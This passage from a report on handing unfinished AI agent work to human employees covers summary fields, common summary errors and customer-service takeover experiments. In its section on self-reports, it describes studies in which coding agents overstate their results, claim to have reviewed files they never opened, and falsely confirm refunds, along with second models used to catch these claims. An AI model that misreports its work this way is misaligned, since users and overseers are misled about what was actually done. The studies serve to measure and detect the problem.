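| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Every model did better with structured notes than with the recent transcript, and the full history worked better than either. The notes helped all six models find relevant code, mainly because the notes preserved older information. They kept 93% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, compared with 13% for the recent transcript. But in the casual chats that Yamashita and Higashinaka studied, the most recent messages were enough. Someone who has to reply and also finish a task needs both the notes and the recent messages.

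Li and colleagues tested prose summaries only with GPT-5.4. Given these summaries, the model met every requirement on 42.8% of tasks, slightly less often than with the recent transcript. The comparison was somewhat unfair to prose, because the length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries. On 429 tasks where the summary was intact and both formats drew on the same information, the average share of requirements met was still three percentage points higher with structured notes.

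Kimi K2's score on that average fell from 82.8 to 79.5 with structured notes, even though it completed more tasks perfectly. Its score rose by 6 points on conversations but fell by 9 on tasks that used tools. A format that suits one receiver or kind of work may therefore not suit another.

The advantage of structured notes also depends on what the test measures. When Li and colleagues added a check on whether the receiver had correctly recorded the order's status, GPT-5.4 still did better with structured notes. The other five models did worse with them, by 4 to 10 points, although only Qwen's decline was clearly larger than chance would explain.

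With the notes, the share of tool-task reports that correctly listed completed actions rose from 77% to 87%. On the coding tasks, the share that described the test results adequately rose from 13% to 39%, though most still did not. The share with correct running totals fell from 75% to 68%, so a summary of a task that involves money should copy the amounts from the records.

A clear record did not always prevent repeated work. In 19 tasks, both formats showed that the first agent had already updated the address. The next agent updated it again in two of the 114 attempts with structured notes and in none with the recent transcript. Two cases are too few to attribute to the format, but they show why a payment system needs its own protection against a second refund.

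GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 85.3% of tasks when it received the correct final state, far more often than when it received the full history. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out the current state from a record of events. If a summary states that the second booking is cancelled and the refund is unpaid, the employee doesn't have to deduce this from 14 messages.

### A complete summary for the double booking

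A summary for the hotel employee could have seven fields, with the supporting message or record cited for each entry. In this version, the bot never asked which booking the customer wanted to keep.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Customer booked the same room twice by mistake and wants the money back for one booking (message 1). |
| Verified facts | Identity confirmed (message 4). Two bookings for the same dates, $240 each (booking system). |
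| Completed actions | Second booking cancelled; first still active (booking system). No refund issued (payment log). |
| Promises | $240 refund by June 9 (message 12). |
| Reason for stopping | Refund is above the bot's $100 limit (refund rules). No other reason. |
| Next decision | Whether to approve the $240 refund. |
| Uncertainties | Customer never said which booking to keep. The bot assumed the first. |

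Below the fields, the employee would see a link to the transcript and the customer's last message, "Thanks. Will it go back to the same card?" None of the seven fields contains that question, but the employee needs to answer it first.

The **request** comes first because the service workers in Poser and colleagues' study considered it among the most important items and the checklist for support summaries requires it. **Verified facts** have their own field, as in SOAP notes, so that the employee can tell them from the bot's conclusions. This field includes only facts the employee would otherwise have to check again.

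The summary should list **completed actions**, because Poser's participants repeated the bot's questions and structured notes in HSC-Bench helped models report finished work. This field should also list important actions the bot has not taken. An employee who reads only that the bot cancelled the booking might assume it had also sent the money.

There is less evidence for a separate **promises** field. HSC-Bench's structured notes included commitments, but the test did not measure the effect of listing them separately. In the 2022 handoff experiment, operators contradicted what their partners had said, which is a related problem but not a broken promise. The reason for the field is mainly practical, since an employee who doesn't know about a promise could break it. A date is safer than "within five days", because someone who opens the case the next day could count from the wrong day.

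Including the **reason for stopping** means the human doesn't have to read the transcript to find out why the agent stopped, as the Norwegian employees did. Xu's handoff design also includes it. In this case, the reason rules out suspected fraud.

The **next decision** corresponds to the action list in I-PASS. The entry presents a choice because an instruction to pay would encourage the employee to accept the bot's plan without checking it. KC and Budathoki saw AI agents follow mistaken explanations from the agents they took over from, and a busy employee might do the same.

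**Uncertainties** come directly after the decision because they could change it. If the customer wanted to keep the second booking, the employee should try to restore it and cancel the first before issuing the refund. I-PASS covers such possibilities under contingency planning, but we can't tell from the hospital study how much that part helped.

There is little evidence for the order of the other fields. They run from what happened to what comes next, and none of these studies compared that order with another. The next decision could reasonably go second, since an employee under pressure may read only a line or two before replying. I-PASS starts with urgency, and a service that deals with stranded travelers or missing medicine should probably do the same. In the hotel case, the refund deadline is enough to show how urgent the request is.

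A larger gap is that none of these studies measured how quickly and accurately employees completed the same unfinished AI task when it was handed to them in different formats. The chat experiments used people but no AI, the hospital study was about doctors handing over to doctors, and HSC-Bench had no human receivers.

The seven fields contain about 100 words, half as many as the average chat in the Alibaba data, so a summary would save only about 25 seconds of reading for a chat of that length. Including the booking and payment status could save more time.

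The employee could also borrow the last step of I-PASS and repeat the main points to the customer: "We've cancelled your second booking and owe you $240. Did you want to keep the first one?" One operator in the 2022 handoff experiment similarly repeated the user's latest words after a switch, which gave the user a chance to correct or add something. This takes one message and could reveal a mistake before the hotel pays any money.

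The same fields would work for unfinished code. The completed actions field would list the changed files and the fixes that failed, and the verified facts field would include the exact test command and its latest result. A developer could then rerun the test before relying on anything else in the summary.

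## Errors in handoff summaries and how to limit them

An employee may act on the summary of the double booking within seconds, so a wrong entry can cost the hotel money or the customer a room. Five kinds of error matter most:

| Error | Entry in the summary | What happened | What the employee may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about a promise | The bot promised the refund within five days | Pay on the usual schedule and break the promise |
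| Invention | "Customer accepted a voucher" | Nobody mentioned a voucher | Send a voucher and keep the $240 |
| Outdated fact | "Both bookings active" | The bot has since cancelled the second | Cancel the first, leaving the customer with no room |
| Attempted action reported as completed | "Refund issued" | The bot requested the refund, but the payment system rejected it | Close the case without paying |
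| Guess stated as fact | "Customer is keeping the first booking" | The bot never asked | Pay without finding out that the customer wanted the second |

The categories overlap, since a refund that never happened is also an invention. It has its own row because part of the log seems to support it. An employee who searches the log for "refund" will find the bot's request and may not look for the rejection that followed.

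### Why the receiver seldom notices

To be sure that a summary is right, the employee would have to compare it with the full record, which is the work the summary should save. A coding agent's log could take most of an hour to read, and reading the agent's notes and then checking them all against the log would take even longer. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of medical uses, similarly warns that verifying AI drafts can cancel out the time they save.

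Omissions are the hardest errors to notice, because a false statement at least gives the employee something to look up.

People also skip checks that take effort. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that junior doctors preparing a handover were more likely to rely on memory for information that took longer to verify, and made more errors as a result. Those doctors were giving the handover, but someone receiving one while a customer waits is under similar pressure.

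### How accurately agents report their own work

Coding agents usually finish by telling the user what they did, and researchers can check these reports against the agents' logs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them and two or more in 23%.

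They also examined 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code skipped every instruction it was meant to run, and the user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the healthy status belonged to the previous version. About 7% of the claims presented a possible cause as an established one. The sample includes only claims that users challenged, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

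Clearing up a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user. The agent spent another 12.7 minutes on it on average, with a median of 5.6 minutes. Neither figure includes the time users spent reading, thinking and running their own checks.

Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line from a file counted as reading it. The agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

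These rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce it. But in every run, the agent could have avoided a misleading report by admitting that it had not read everything.

In customer service, the equivalent error is confirming an action that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated chats from τ²-bench. In one, the agent told the customer that it had refunded $686, but the database had no record of a refund. About one in ten airline and retail chats ended with a false confirmation. These chats made up nearly half of the failures in those two settings, and that share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

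None of these three studies examined summaries written for an escalation. An agent that escalates can't claim to have finished the task, though it can still misreport individual steps. An employee may also encounter a false confirmation later. When the customer returns to ask about the missing $686, the employee will open a chat in which the agent confirmed the payment.

### AI-drafted notes in hospitals

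Hospital drafting tools summarize care that other people gave, so their errors show how well an AI summarizes a record of work it didn't do. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three emergency physicians rated notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to inpatient care. Each patient had one note by a physician and one by a system built on Llama 2, a 2023 model.

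The AI notes averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness, and the physicians' notes averaged 4.90. The paper also reports "incorrectness" rates of 9.6% and 2.0%. These match the gap between each average and 5, as a percentage of 5, so they don't appear to mean that 9.6% of the notes or statements were wrong.

Missing information worried the reviewers more than invented details did. In 13 of 150 ratings of the AI notes, they judged that missing information could cause harm at the second most serious level on their scale. They gave no such rating to the physicians' notes. They found five invented details in the AI notes, all of which posed little or no risk.

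Studies of newer models also found more omissions than inventions. Eleven doctors at Stanford spent ten weeks using a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize hospital stays, as TechTarget reports in *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. In feedback on 100 of these discharge summaries, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and inventions in 2%, according to MacKenzie's *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*.

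In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), Genes, Simon and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 50 emergency cases under the I-PASS headings. Clinicians raised safety concerns about 6% of the summaries. They noted six omissions of essential information, such as medications or test results, and disagreed eight times with the AI's description of matters such as the patient's stability. These clinicians were handing off the patients, so they could recognize errors that a receiving doctor might have believed.

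Even a low error rate per sentence can leave errors in many notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, and an omission rate of 3.45%. If the inventions occurred independently, about 14% of ten-sentence notes would contain at least one.

Some errors make a vague statement look exact. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (Jalilian, Barra and colleagues, 2026), an AI listened to five simulated handoffs from the operating room to intensive care and made 18 errors in its notes. When a speaker described blood loss only as "minimal", the AI wrote "minimal (~50 mL)". A doctor reading that would assume somebody had measured or estimated the amount. Many of the other errors came from mishearing medical terms,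 which wouldn't happen in a text chat.

An AI could mark uncertain statements for the receiver, but it first has to recognize them. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of only 41% at finding vague or hedged remarks, such as "I think ENT reviewed him". Two experienced nurses agreed on which remarks were uncertain only slightly more often than chance would produce, so people might miss them too. The model scored 84% when it only had to find explicit statements that something was unknown. Stating an unknown outright, as in "Customer never said which booking to keep", is therefore safer than hedging with "probably".

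### Comparing the log with a person's account

Bishop and colleagues tried to reduce errors by comparing two accounts of a task before a language model wrote the summary. Thirteen students played a game set in a simplified hospital, fetching items for five patients and carrying messages to and from staff. They had ten minutes, too little to finish the game, and a two-minute memory test interrupted them. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor.

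The game's log recorded movements, pickups and deliveries, but deliberately left out the conversations in which patients explained what they needed. The software combined the log with the player's report in six steps:

1. **Extract facts.** Fixed rules turn the log into typed facts, such as where a person is or what a patient needs. A language model rewrites the player's report in set sentence patterns, and software converts these into the same types of fact.
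2. **Match names.** The software works out which people and objects appear in both accounts. A language model helps with phrases such as "someone to the north".
3. **Mark conflicts.** Each fact in the report is either confirmed by the log, new or in conflict with it. If the log puts a patient in Room 1 and the player puts her in Room 3, the software keeps both facts and marks the conflict.
4. **Keep the provenance.** Every fact carries a record of whether it came from the log, the report or both.
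5. **Remove outdated facts.** "Lily needs medicine" disappears once a later event shows that she received it.
6. **Write the report.** A language model receives the remaining facts, arranged by room, and describes the unfinished tasks.

In the hotel case, the third step would show that "refund issued" was wrong if the payment log recorded a rejection, and the fifth step would remove "both bookings active".

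### How the scoring works

Bishop and colleagues estimated how much searching each report would save the next player. For each patient, a report could earn credit for the patient's location, what the patient needed and where to find it. An exact location earned full credit, and a partial one earned

credit = 1 − (rooms that fit the description / rooms the player would otherwise search).

If a report narrows five possible rooms to two, it therefore earns 60% of the credit. Misinformation has a separate score, which adds up the searching associated with each false fact. The two scores form a combined cost:

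combined cost = (largest possible saving − actual saving) + 3 × misinformation.

A lower combined cost is better. The table shows the medians for reports written with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and for the players' own reports.

| Report | Combined cost | Search cost saved | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own report | 1,151 | 159 | 136 |
| Direct summary of both accounts by a language model | 773 | Not clearly different from the pipeline | 180 |
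| Six-step pipeline | 370 | 549 | 46 |
| Pipeline with the log alone | 275 | Less than the full pipeline | 0 |

The log alone has the best (lowest) combined score because the formula triples the misinformation score, and the log contained almost no misinformation. Adding the player's report saved more searching, because only the player had heard the patients' requests. But it also introduced misremembered names and places, some of which the log could not correct. At the pipeline's median, misinformation adds 137 to the combined score. Bishop and colleagues chose the multiplier of three by hand, and a smaller one could change the ranking, so they based their conclusions on the separate scores.

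Based on those scores, the full pipeline is better for a receiver who needs as much information as possible, and the log alone is better for one who must avoid false leads. The direct summary saved about as much searching as the pipeline but contained roughly four times as much misinformation, because it repeated the players' mistakes and added false claims found in neither account. Listing every known fact made the report longer and did not clearly save more searching than listing only what mattered for the unfinished tasks.

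The pipeline's advantage disappeared when a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, wrote the reports. The median combined cost was 203 for the direct summary and 233 for the pipeline. The pipeline still records where each fact came from, which could help someone investigate a mistake, but it might not give a company using a leading model more accurate summaries.

The experiment also differs from an AI's handoff. People did the unfinished work, and nobody took over from them, so the savings are estimates rather than measurements of a receiver's performance. The scoring gave no credit for advice on how to approach the task, although advice and other lessons from experience made up 35% of the players' reports on average. The game's log was also always accurate.

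A chatbot's log normally includes the whole conversation, so the log alone would be more useful in the hotel case than it was in the game, because it would contain the customer's request and the bot's promise. The bot's own account of its work would add less new information and could still include false claims.

### Which remedies are worth their cost

An employee who can't check everything can still check the entries that would do the most damage if they were wrong. A check is worthwhile when

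chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

At $30 an hour, a 20-second look at the payment log costs about 17 cents. If a wrong entry would lead the hotel to pay the $240 twice, the check is worthwhile even if the entry is wrong only once in 1,000 cases. Confirming why the customer booked twice would take just as long and change nothing.

Software can remove the need for some checks by copying facts directly from company records. In Hartman and colleagues' system, fixed rules filled in laboratory results, vital signs and medications, while the language model wrote sections such as the patient's history and the care plan. The hotel could do the same with the bookings and the refund's amount and status. This prevents a model from inventing or rewording those entries and takes none of the employee's time, although the hotel has to pay to connect its systems.

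The refund field has to come from the payment system's response, because the bot's request shows only that it attempted a refund. The field should also update when the employee opens the case, since the refund's status may have changed while the customer waited. The promise exists only in the chat, so it can't be taken from booking or payment records.

A link to the promise lets the employee confirm it in a few seconds. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, recommends that medical summaries identify their source documents and dates, separate documented facts from interpretation, and let clinicians verify high-risk items. Links can expose inventions and guesses, because no message will support them, but they don't reveal omissions. They can also give false reassurance about actions, for example by linking to a message in which the bot wrongly told the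 customer "I've issued your refund". An entry about an action should link to the booking or payment record instead.

A second AI could follow the links and check every entry, but Advani found that older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were poor at this. When asked to tell false confirmations from real successes in the simulated chats, they were misled by confident closing messages, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

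Yang and colleagues had better results using GPT-6 Astra to check coding reports. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. When they gave it a procedure for comparing each claim with the log, based on the error types they had found, it caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. This requires a strong model to go through the log again, but the employee has to review only the alarms. The check covers only what the report contains, so it would not catch a promise that the report left out.

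Marking conflicts also shows the employee where to look. An entry such as "Bot confirmed the refund, but the payment system rejected it" takes seconds to read and prevents a costly mistake. The method works only when two sources cover the same fact, and it fails if both are wrong. Bishop and colleagues' software did not label conflicts or provenance in the finished reports, so their experiment can't show whether readers would use such labels.

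The customer can supply some of what the summary left out. If the employee repeats the main points, the customer can correct a wrong guess about which booking to keep. The employee could also ask, "Did we promise you anything else?", which could reveal the five-day deadline. But customers may misremember or exaggerate a promise, so the employee should find it in the chat before agreeing to anything expensive.

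Customers are less able to catch a false confirmation when they can't see whether the action was done. In Advani's data, false confirmations made up only 3% of failures in phone support, where the simulated customer could check the phone, compared with 45% to 48% in airline and retail service. Advani treats this as an observation, because no other setting let the customer check and phone support differed in other ways too. A hotel guest can check for a cancellation email but may not be able to tell for several days whether a refund is on its way, so the employee has to check the payment system.

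## What happened when people took over from AI in customer service

An employee with a good summary and enough time can still fail to fix a conversation that an AI began badly. Alibaba's August 2024 experiment on Taobao provides the most detailed evidence of how such attempts turn out, because the company randomly chose which workers would supervise an AI agent.

### The Alibaba experiment

Wang and colleagues followed 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August, people handled every chat. From August 15 to 31, 302 of the workers supervised the AI agent, while the other 345 kept handling chats themselves.

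The agent handled only "AI-eligible" chats, which were about standard problems such as a failed payment and made up 5.8% of the total. Supervisors resolved all their other chats themselves. In the comparison group, people handled both kinds. Wang and colleagues then compared how each group's results changed between the two periods:

| Chats | Duration | Customer rating (out of 5) | Repeat contact within seven days |
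|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.1% | No clear change (+0.06) | No clear change (+0.3 points) |
| AI-eligible | −15.5% | −0.41 | No clear change (+2.3 points) |
| AI-ineligible | −1.8% | +0.09 | No clear change (+0.2 points) |

Wang and colleagues report a 16.8% drop in duration for AI-eligible chats because they read changes in the logarithm of duration directly as percentages. The exact conversion gives a 15.5% drop, and the difference between the two methods is greater for larger changes.

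Customers got faster service from the supervised agent but liked it less. It is less clear whether the agent also solved fewer problems. Across the study, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week. For AI-eligible chats, the agent increased this rate by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. That increase could be due to chance, but the data are compatible with anything from a very small decrease to an increase of about five points. When Wang and colleagues analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Their conclusion that the agent had little effect on repeat contact is therefore sound for Taobao's service as a whole but less certain for the chats the agent handled.

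The ratings also need some caution, since customers rated only 17% of chats.

### Three kinds of takeover

Wang and colleagues examined 11,069 of the supervised chats more closely. The agent finished 35% of them by itself, and a worker took over the rest. Some takeovers followed a technical alert, which meant that the customer's request had moved beyond what the agent could do. Others followed an emotional alert, which meant that the customer seemed frustrated or doubted the service, and sometimes doubted whether a person was answering. In the remaining takeovers, the worker stepped in before any alert.

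In one reproduced chat, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent checked and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker took over, asked the customer to confirm the order number and found that the refund had left out a service fee. The worker arranged to pay the rest, and the customer wrote "Really Thanks".

To judge the takeovers, Wang and colleagues paired each chat with a similar one that a worker in the comparison group had handled from the start. They matched the chats on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past results. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from their matches.

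| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert | 4,879 | +21% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Emotional alert | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% | No clear difference | −0.86 |

The durations are again exact conversions, so the 40.8% increase that Wang and colleagues report for emotional alerts becomes 50%.

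After a technical alert, workers made up for the agent's limits, though this took some extra time. After an emotional alert, customers waited longer, came back more often and gave much lower ratings. Chats in which the worker stepped in early had better results than those with emotional alerts, but the evidence is stronger for repeat contact than for ratings. Ratings fell 0.40 points less when the worker stepped in early than after an emotional alert, but this difference could be due to chance because customers rated so few of these chats.

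Weighted by number of chats, about two thirds of the decline in ratings came from chats that nobody took over, and less than a fifth came from chats with emotional alerts. Customers whose chats stayed with the AI agent were no more likely to return than those who dealt with a person, so Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked how the agent communicated. A faster route to a person would help them only if someone noticed that they were unhappy.

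### What workers did after taking over

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to score the content of workers' messages after each takeover. In a sample of 500 chats, its scores matched the labels that two research assistants had agreed on at least 92% of the time.

| After the takeover | Technical alert | Emotional alert | Worker stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
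| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Back-and-forth exchanges with the worker | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |

Workers were about as empathetic with angry customers as with others, but they asked less, offered less and took the initiative less often. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after learning that effort makes no difference. They argue that by the time the emotional alert came, workers thought the chat could no longer be saved. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less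 because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

Most of these differences are small. After an emotional alert, workers sent one message fewer than after a technical one and replied one second later, a delay that could be due to chance. The difference in the worker's share of exchanges is large, but it is weak evidence about effort, because a worker who takes over later has a smaller share of the conversation even when working just as hard. Judging by the averages, the agent had already had six or seven exchanges with the customer before an emotional takeover, compared with about three before a technical one.

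Workers may also have asked fewer questions because the customer had already answered them, or sent fewer messages because angry customers left. The gap in initiative is harder to explain innocently, although it was also inferred from the workers' messages rather than from asking them why they behaved as they did.

The workers' pay may have contributed. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied their pay by a bonus that depended on quality. For AI-eligible chats, it paid by the number of chats, so a worker who spent ten minutes calming a customer may have earned no more than one who ended the chat quickly. The same rule covered all three kinds of takeover, so it can't explain the differences between them on its own, but it would discourage effort most in the chats that took longest to rescue.

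### How much the random assignment can prove

Alibaba assigned workers at random, so the experiment is strong evidence about the effects of replacing people with a supervised agent in eligible chats. It can't show which part of the arrangement lowered the ratings. It also can't show whether supervising a chat makes someone better at taking it over, because no group used the agent without supervisors and none passed the agent's failed chats to on-call receivers.

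The comparison of the three kinds of takeover is weaker, because nobody assigned chats to them at random. Matching made the chats alike at the beginning, but the type of takeover depended on what happened later. Most customers in chats with an emotional alert became angry during the chat. Their first messages averaged 1.73 on a five-point scale of negative emotion, barely more than the 1.66 in chats the agent finished.

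The agent may have caused that anger, but some customers would have been angry with anyone. Suppose ten customers open with the same question about a coupon, and two learn that theirs has expired. Those two complain and trigger the emotional alert. Their matches in the comparison group are typical of all ten customers, most of whom get good news. The emotional chats will therefore look worse even if the agent and the worker both did everything right.

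The 0.93-point drop therefore combines the damage done by the agent, the difficulty of the cases and any weakness in the human takeover, and the experiment can't separate them.

The same problem affects the advice to step in early. Takeovers prompted by emotional alerts came later in the chat than other takeovers, when customers were already more upset. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that timing matters, but workers who stepped in on their own may have picked the chats they thought they could save. The chats they picked seem to have led to less repeat contact than chats that people handled from the start. If that difference is real, selection is a likely reason, since it is hard to see how starting badly with the AI agent would help.

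Alibaba could test the effect of timing directly by alerting a random half of its supervisors at the first sign of a customer's frustration and the other half later, when the current alerts go out. Earlier alerts would interrupt workers more often, so the company would have to measure the effect on their other chats.

### Better service in the other chats

Customers in the supervisors' AI-ineligible chats gave slightly higher ratings and got slightly faster service, even though the AI agent took no part in them. These chats were so numerous that they account for more than half of the overall time saved.

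Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention. Supervisors had about as many chats open at once as other workers, but they switched away from each AI-ineligible chat 0.15 fewer times on average and spent about six seconds less away from it. That is only about 3% of the average time away, which was 213 seconds, but it is enough to explain most of the time saved, which was 1.8% of an average chat, or about eight seconds. It is less clear whether customers would notice those six seconds and give a higher rating.

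The pay rules could also have encouraged supervisors to concentrate on the chats that counted toward their quality bonus. In either case, they may have given less attention to the chats they were supposed to be monitoring as a result.

### Customers who arrive from a failed bot

A customer who has just dealt with a failed bot may not believe that a person has taken over. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment in which Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas found signs of this. The experiment covered 138 employees and more than 250,000 chats at a meal-delivery subscription company, which gave the employees an AI tool that suggested replies. According to Zhang and Narayandas's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, employees received the tool on different dates, in an order unrelated to their experience or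 speed.

Employees replied 22% faster with the tool, and customers' messages generally became more positive. But when a bot had failed before the transfer, very fast replies made customers suspect they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood.

This finding makes the Alibaba results harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues treated slower replies as a possible sign that workers were giving up. A short pause might help after a bot has failed. However, the meal company randomized access to the tool, not the length of the pause, and employees who replied slowly may also have written better answers. To reassure customers without making them wait, a company could try having employees mention something specific from the earlier chat, such as the $240 refund in the hotel case.

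Employees also used a smaller share of AI suggestions word for word (1.8 percentage points lower) when the bot had failed to understand the customer. Zhang and Narayandas could not tell whether employees trusted the tool less or expected the customer to dislike anything that sounded automated.

The tool did little for customers who were complaining about the same thing again. An employee who takes over a chat can't solve a recurring problem without the power to fix its cause. One customer, for example, kept receiving the wrong meals after the company opened a new fulfillment center. Company data could show the employee where the problem came from, and the customer was offered credit but called this "not a solution".

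### Why receivers' results can get worse

When a chatbot solves the simple problems, people are left with the harder ones. In Alibaba's data, the difference was visible in the customer's first message. In chats that later set off a technical alert, that message averaged 13 words, compared with eight in chats the AI agent finished, and was slightly more negative and more urgent. After-sales problems made up about 20% of the chats with alerts and 3% of those the AI agent finished.

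This selection can make employees look worse even if their work hasn't changed. Suppose they solve 95% of easy chats, taking five minutes each, and 70% of hard ones, taking 12 minutes each. A new chatbot then solves 500 of the 600 easy chats by itself.

| | Before the chatbot | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy chats reaching employees | 600 | 100 |
| Hard chats reaching employees | 400 | 400 |
| Share employees solve | 85% | 75% |
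| Average time per chat | 7.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Total working time | 130 hours | 88 hours |

Employees handle each kind of chat as well as before, but their success rate falls by ten points and their average chat takes over a third longer. The company also saves less than it might expect, because employees' work has fallen by only a third, even though they handle half as many chats. If the chatbot annoys the customers it can't help, the hard chats also become harder, so the success rate falls further and the average chat takes even longer.

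A fair comparison has to match chats by type of problem and by the customer's mood at takeover. Otherwise, a bonus based on average ratings would penalize the employees who take over the most failed chats.

*Replacing Rule-Based Bots with AI Agents* (K R, Kausikan and colleagues, 2026) compared the support tickets that reached employees at a business software company in the seven months before and the seven months after it replaced its rule-based chatbot with an AI agent. With the AI agent, more tickets reached employees and a larger share of them involved troubleshooting, but resolution improved after an initial transition period.

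These are early findings. Tickets increased, although companies usually want a better chatbot to reduce them. The agent may have escalated cases that the old bot would have left unresolved, which would be good for customers. The company may also have gained customers or released a product with more faults. Comparing two periods can't rule out such causes. It also can't show whether resolution improved because the agent passed on better information or because employees learned to work with it.

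Customers also do some of the selection themselves. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, a later version of the study by Kagan and colleagues, found that people used chatbots less when more was at stake. If customers can choose, those with the most to lose may go directly to a person. If a company removes that choice, they must go through the chatbot first, and those it fails to help will bring employees an important problem after one failed attempt to solve it.

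Handling such cases constantly could wear employees down. Wang and colleagues considered having some workers only supervise the agent. These specialists might notice frustration sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the agent had already disappointed, and they could lose the skills they gain from ordinary chats. Lu told Tuck School of Business that companies must consider how constantly facing upset customers would affect these workers' morale, and suggested giving them extra training, incentives and recognition. The experiment lasted 17 days and did not include a specialist group, so exhaustion and lost skills are plausible but untested risks.

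The agent in the experiment dates from 2024, and current agents could probably finish more of these chats. People would then take over fewer chats, but those chats would be harder on average.

### When a customer who gives up counts as a success

Many companies judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. Quiq's *Daily Harvest crafts their first*, a chatbot vendor's account of its work for a meal company, says 60% containment reduced the number of conversations employees handled. Sacra's *AI support agents vs help desk SaaS*, written for investors, goes further and describes contained conversations as "resolved without human intervention".

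A chatbot conversation can also end without an employee because the customer gave up. Suppose 100 customers use a chatbot that solves 50 of their problems. Of the other 50 customers, 30 reach an employee and 20 give up. Employees solve 90% of the problems that reach them. If the company then hides the button for reaching an employee and ten more customers give up, the number of conversations that end without an employee rises from 70 to 80, while the number of problems solved falls from 77 to 68.

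| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the chatbot | 50 | 50 |
| Gave up | 20 | 30 |
| Reached an employee | 30 | 20 |
| Solved by an employee | 27 | 18 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Problems solved | 77% | 68% |

The containment rate rises by ten points because ten people gave up, and nine fewer people get their problem solved.

A chat that stays with the AI agent and ends politely may still leave the customer's problem unsolved. In the Alibaba experiment, 35% of the supervised chats stayed with the agent. Across the whole study, an average of 43% of customers came back within a week. If the same rate applied to the chats that stayed with the agent, only about 20% of the supervised chats were handled entirely by the agent without the customer returning within a week.

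### Better measures of a handoff

Four other measures reveal more about whether a handoff worked, though each can mislead if a company uses it alone:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions: how often the employee asks for something the customer has already supplied | Context that was lost or that the employee didn't read | Some questions are sensible checks, such as confirming an order number before paying |
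| Repeated steps: how often someone redoes finished work | A poor record of completed actions | A first attempt may have failed and need repeating |
| Second transfers: how often the first employee has to pass the customer on | Bad routing, or an employee without enough authority | The number falls if employees keep cases they can't solve |
| Contact within days: how often the customer returns about the same problem | Problems that nobody solved | Customers who give up don't return, while some satisfied customers come back to check on progress |

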